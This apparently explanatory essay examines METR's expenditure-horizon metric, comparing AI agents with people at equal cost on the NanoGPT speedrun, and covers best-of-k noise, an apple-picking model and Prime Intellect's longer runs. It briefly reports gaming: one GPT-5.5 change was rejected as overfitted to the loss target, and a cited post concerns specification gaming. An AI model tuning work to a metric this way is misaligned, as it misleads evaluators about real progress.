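In a July 2026 study, METR compared people and agents at equal spending instead of equal hours. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more below that budget and the person achieves more above it, so an agent with a $3,000 horizon is a better choice than a person for someone with $1,000 to spend, but not for someone with $10,000.

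The comparison gives a horizon only if the agent starts ahead and the person later overtakes it, as happened in PaperBench and RE-Bench. An agent that stayed ahead at every budget would have no horizon. METR writes that if agents did this across AI research, the research would be automated by many definitions.

### A training run that fell from 45 minutes to under two

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, so lower is better. Contestants may change the model's design, the training schedule and the low-level code that runs on the chips. Each record builds on the code of the one before.

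Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an April note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by how original the idea was. Shallow ideas (such as switching to a newer software library) and moderately difficult ones together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas made it about 1.5 times faster again. One of these was Muon, a method of adjusting a model's weights during training, which developers have since used for much larger models. Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person, and METR rated none of them as deep.

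### Sixteen hours for one percent

To estimate what people's progress costs, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records. They estimated their hours on six of these, which together gained 9.8% and took about 142 hours, or 14 hours for each 1%. The records varied widely, with one gaining 1.3% in 5 hours and another gaining 0.3% in 16 hours. Both contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed.

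METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate the hours. Its estimates averaged 10 hours for each 1%, but its total for the six records from the interviews was about 37% too low. METR multiplied the estimates by 1.58 to match the interviews, which gives about 16 hours for each 1%. That costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

By the same estimates, all 82 records took about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000. The first 19 or so account for about $50,000 and mostly brought in known techniques. The other $200,000 of work cut training time by 57%. That equals about 84 successive cuts of 1% (0.99⁸⁴ ≈ 0.43), at roughly $2,400 each. METR was surprised that the cost per cut stayed steady while training time halved, because good ideas should become harder to find. The steady cost lets METR draw the human side as a straight line.

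### Up to $10,000 for each agent

METR started six agents, each with a different model, from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model fees and chips, and had access to 32 H100s. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, gained nothing and had horizons of zero. (METR's summary rounds the range to $0 to $3,000.)

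The same data allow a rough comparison of Opus 4.8 with a person under the other matching rules. The person's figures below are based on METR's rate of 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1%.

| Rule | Person's hours | Person's gain | Gain of one Opus 4.8 run | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-cost, $1,000 | 7 | 0.4% | more than 0.4% | AI |
| Equal-cost, $10,000 | 67 | 4% | 1.5% | person |
| One-run and equal-hours, 120 h | 120 | 7.5% | 1.5% | person |
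| Same-clock, five working days, k = 1 | 40 | 2.5% | 1.5% | person |

METR ran each model only once, so the table can't show what several copies would achieve in the same amount of time. If all the gains of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be combined in one program, they would add up to about 2.5%, which matches what one person gains in a working week. The true combined gain would probably be smaller, because both agents got part of their speedup by changing how training continues after its planned schedule ends. The two runs could have cost $20,000 together, while the person's week costs $6,000.

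The maintainer of the speedrun reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's into the contest's code. He liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by timing each part of a training step. He would have rejected another of its changes, which stopped training part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, because it was fitted too closely to that target. With only the changes he would accept, Opus 4.8's speed-up is 0.9%. A person would achieve that for $2,250, so the horizon would be at most $2,250.

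### The luck in a best-so-far curve

Progress charts for agents often show the best score so far, which can never get worse. Training time and final loss also vary a little between runs of the same code, so an agent that tests many variants and keeps the best result will seem to make progress even when none of the variants is better.

Picking the fastest of many noisy measurements can produce an apparent gain even when no variant is faster. Suppose, for illustration, that the measured time of an unchanged program has a standard deviation of 0.3%. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants in METR's study. If all of them were exactly as fast as the original, the best would still look about 3.1 standard deviations faster, an apparent gain of 0.9%. Averaging eight runs per variant divides the noise by the square root of eight and reduces the false gain to about 0.3%, which would still be about a third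 of GPT-5.5's real gain.

The remedy is to choose a program first and then time it again in fresh runs, without counting the lucky results that led to its choice. The new average can be above or below the true value. METR ran more than 40 new timings of each program with claimed progress and each of the three best programs from every $500 of spending. The final programs from Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were no faster than the starting point, although their curves had shown progress.

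This problem affects any best-of-k score that comes from the same noisy measurement used to choose the winner. More copies produce more lucky results, so the reported best score can rise with k even if the chosen program is no better.

### Why not run the agent twice?

METR asks why, if an agent can beat a person for $1,000, people shouldn't run it twice and get twice the gain. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model gives one answer. In the model, the apples on a tree stand for possible improvements to a program. A robot quickly picks the low apples but can't reach the high ones, while a person picks more slowly but can reach them all.

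Let L be the share of improvements that agents can find, and x the total effort spent. With each small amount of effort, agents find a fixed fraction of the reachable improvements that are left, at a rate a. The reachable improvements left then shrink as e^(−ax), so

share found by agents = L(1 − e^(−ax)).

People search in the same way at a slower rate h, but nothing is out of reach:

share found by people = 1 − e^(−hx).

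In the following invented example, L = 0.6, a = 1 and h = 0.2, so agents search five times as fast as people but can find only 60% of the improvements.

| Effort on each side | Found by agents | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 18% |
| 2 | 52% | 33% |
| 4.5 | 59% | 59% |
| 8 | 60% | 80% |

With equal effort, the person overtakes the agent at about 4.5 units. If effort is measured in money, that is the agent's expenditure horizon.

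Now suppose the two sides have the same clock time and the AI side has unlimited copies. The copies find everything within their reach almost at once and then stay at 60%. The person reaches 60% when e^(−0.2x) falls to 0.4, at x = ln(2.5)/0.2, or about 4.6 units. With unlimited copies, she therefore overtakes the AI side only a tenth of a unit later.

At 4.5 units, one agent is as good as one person, but Cunningham and Shetty write that "two agents are not as good as two humans". Two people who each work 4.5 units find 83% of the improvements between them, while two agents find 60%.

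A second agent run can still be worth buying if the first was short. In the example, the first unit of agent effort finds 38% of the improvements and the second adds 14 percentage points. A person's first unit would find 18% if she started on the original program. After one unit of agent work, only 62% of the improvements are left, so her first unit would find about 11% of the total, and the second agent unit is the better buy.

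The best plan is to pay for agents first and then switch to people. An agent's next bit of effort finds a times the reachable improvements that are left, while a person's finds h times all the improvements that are left. The two are equal when

x = (1/a) × ln[L(a − h) / ((1 − L)h)],

which is ln 6, or about 1.8 units, with these numbers. By then the agent has found half of all the improvements, with 10% still within its reach and 40% beyond it. Its next bit of effort finds improvements at a rate of 1 × 0.10, and a person's at 0.2 × 0.50, which is the same.

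With a budget of 4.5 units, agents alone or people alone would find 59% of the improvements. Spending 1.8 units on agents and 2.7 on people would raise this to 71%. The agents would receive 40% of the money but make 70% of the improvements found. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, makes the general point that the share of money spent on agents is a poor guide to their value, because their returns diminish faster than people's.

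### A ceiling or a lucky draw

If each run's score is instead a random draw from a bell curve, the best of k scores keeps rising slowly as k grows, so enough copies would beat any person. But in the apple-picking model, no number of copies can get past L.

The two approaches also use the copies' work differently. Best-of-k keeps one copy's program and discards the rest, while the apple-picking model adds up everything the copies have found. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable improvements, 60 of them within an agent's reach, and each copy searches independently for one unit of effort. The averages would be:

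| Copies | Improvements in the best copy's program | Improvements after merging all the programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 40 | 52 |
| 100 | 47 | 60 |

Using copies raises the top score in both columns, but merging their programs raises it much more than choosing one of them. Merging also takes more work, because someone has to combine the programs and check that the changes don't interfere with one another.

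Real copies may add less than this, because their searches aren't independent. In a similar contest to train an image-recognition program quickly, four of five Claude Fable 5 runs found the same idea of training on small images first and larger ones later, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Merging the five programs would provide that improvement only once.

Three kinds of data would help distinguish a ceiling from a lucky draw. The simplest is many runs of the same agent, with the winners timed again. If scores follow a bell curve, going from 10 copies to 100 should raise the true best score by about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 should add somewhat less. If there is a ceiling, the true best score should stop rising as copies are added.

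Researchers could also estimate how many improvements are within reach by counting how many appear in more than one run. Suppose two runs find ten each and eight are the same. The second run found 80% of what the first found, so it probably found about 80% of everything within reach, which would be 12 or 13 in total. If only two were the same, the estimate would be about 50. This method underestimates the total when some improvements are much easier to find than others, because both runs will find the easy ones.

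The most direct test would be to give an agent's finished program to a fresh copy of the same agent and to a person. If the apple-picking model is right, the copy should find very little to improve, while the person should still gain 1% about every 16 hours.

METR's six runs can't settle the matter because no model ran twice. The experiment with about a hundred Qwen agents per task gives some evidence against a fixed ceiling. On the attention program, lone agents seemed to hit a ceiling, but teams that shared their findings got past it. Once a teammate has made one change, an agent may be able to find a further change that it couldn't have found alone. The apple-picking model leaves this out because it treats every improvement as separate.

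### Newer models and longer runs

METR's study did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers 153 runs with 18 models, including these three. The runs used a different track of the speedrun, in which contestants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, mainly by changing the optimizer (the method that adjusts the model's weights). The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was 2,600. They had eight H200 chips and no internet access.

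The results below come from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The percentages show how much of the 690-step gap to the human claim each model's best run closed.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Gap closed | Final steps | Gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 41% | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 36% | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
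| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 16% | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 19% | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed ten times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5, though it ran about eight times as long. It kept improving after the first day, but far more slowly, and these two points can't show whether it was close to a ceiling. These results don't give an expenditure horizon because Prime Intellect didn't estimate what the human progress on this track had cost. Fable 5's long run used about 1,670 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the chips alone would cost about $5,000, the same as 33 hours of a person's time.

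Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one after about 24 hours. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps. If the step counts are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the best of three runs would need about 40 fewer steps than the average run. An average one-day run with Fable 5 would then need about 3,050 steps.

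Fable 5's long run and two abandoned one-day runs would total about eleven days of work, which allows a rough comparison of copies and time. The best of eleven separate one-day runs would need about 2,975 steps, while the long run got down to 2,726. For the same total hours, a long run was much better than the best of many short ones because the agent could keep building on its own results.

Prime Intellect's description of the runs supports this explanation. Almost all the models found similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new. The stronger models did better mainly because they tested ideas more carefully. They repeated experiments with borderline results, returned to ideas that had failed with an earlier version of the program, and removed changes that no longer helped. Late in its run, Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made the program worse separately but better together.

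Two other experiments show how much the results depend on the starting point and the budget. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps on the optimizer track, with Opus reaching 2,930. The agents used about 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost $42,000 at the same assumed price, enough to pay for 280 hours of a person's time. In NanoGPT-Bench, a test by Intology that Prime Intellect cites, agents worked for about 2.7 days on eight chips and recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

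### How much the horizon depends on its assumptions

The human cost is the least certain number in METR's calculation, so METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher cost. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost of a 1% gain gives the gain at which the agent and the person are equal.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Gain at that point | GPT-5.5 horizon | Gain at that point |
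|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

If people are cheaper than METR thinks, the agents are hardly worth using alone, and GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. METR expects the gain to change less than the horizon when the human cost changes. This fits the increase in human cost from $2,500 to $10,000, but the gain for Opus 4.8 rises elevenfold between $1,000 and $2,500.

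The true cost is probably above $2,500, because METR left out some of the human work. One contributor estimated that he spent another 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours for the six records in the interviews. If including this time doubled the cost of 1% to $5,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be around $7,000. METR also left out what people spent on chips, but this was only $3,000 to $4,000 for each of the two contributors across all their records.

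METR's harness, the software the agents worked through, probably made them look too expensive. The agents had constant access to 32 chips and ran many experiments, while the contributors mostly used one chip at a time. But cheaper experiments would not raise the horizon much. Opus 4.8's final gain was about 1.5%, which a person could achieve for $3,750, so the horizon can't exceed $3,750 unless the agent finds more improvements. A better harness might help it do that. Prime Intellect's long runs, which used newer models and a different harness, suggest there were more improvements to find.

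Training data could distort the result in the agents' favour. In earlier trials, METR started agents from record 12, and Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", which were later records from its training data. METR discarded these trials and moved the start to record 78. None of the models showed knowledge of records after 78. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they train their models on the speedrun. Such training could make the agents look better than they would on a new problem. But record 78 already included improvements from AI systems, so some of the easiest ones for an agent to find were no longer available.

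The study also compares people alone with agents alone, though many researchers now work with agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with AI for eight hours to speed up another training script. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working alone. It also matched participants on human time, not on money.

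At Anthropic, people working with AI appear to speed up research more than agents working alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 METR investigation, which found that much of the recent speedup came from people using models as research assistants. An agent's expenditure horizon does not measure this benefit, so a company could gain a great deal from a model whose horizon is only a few thousand dollars.
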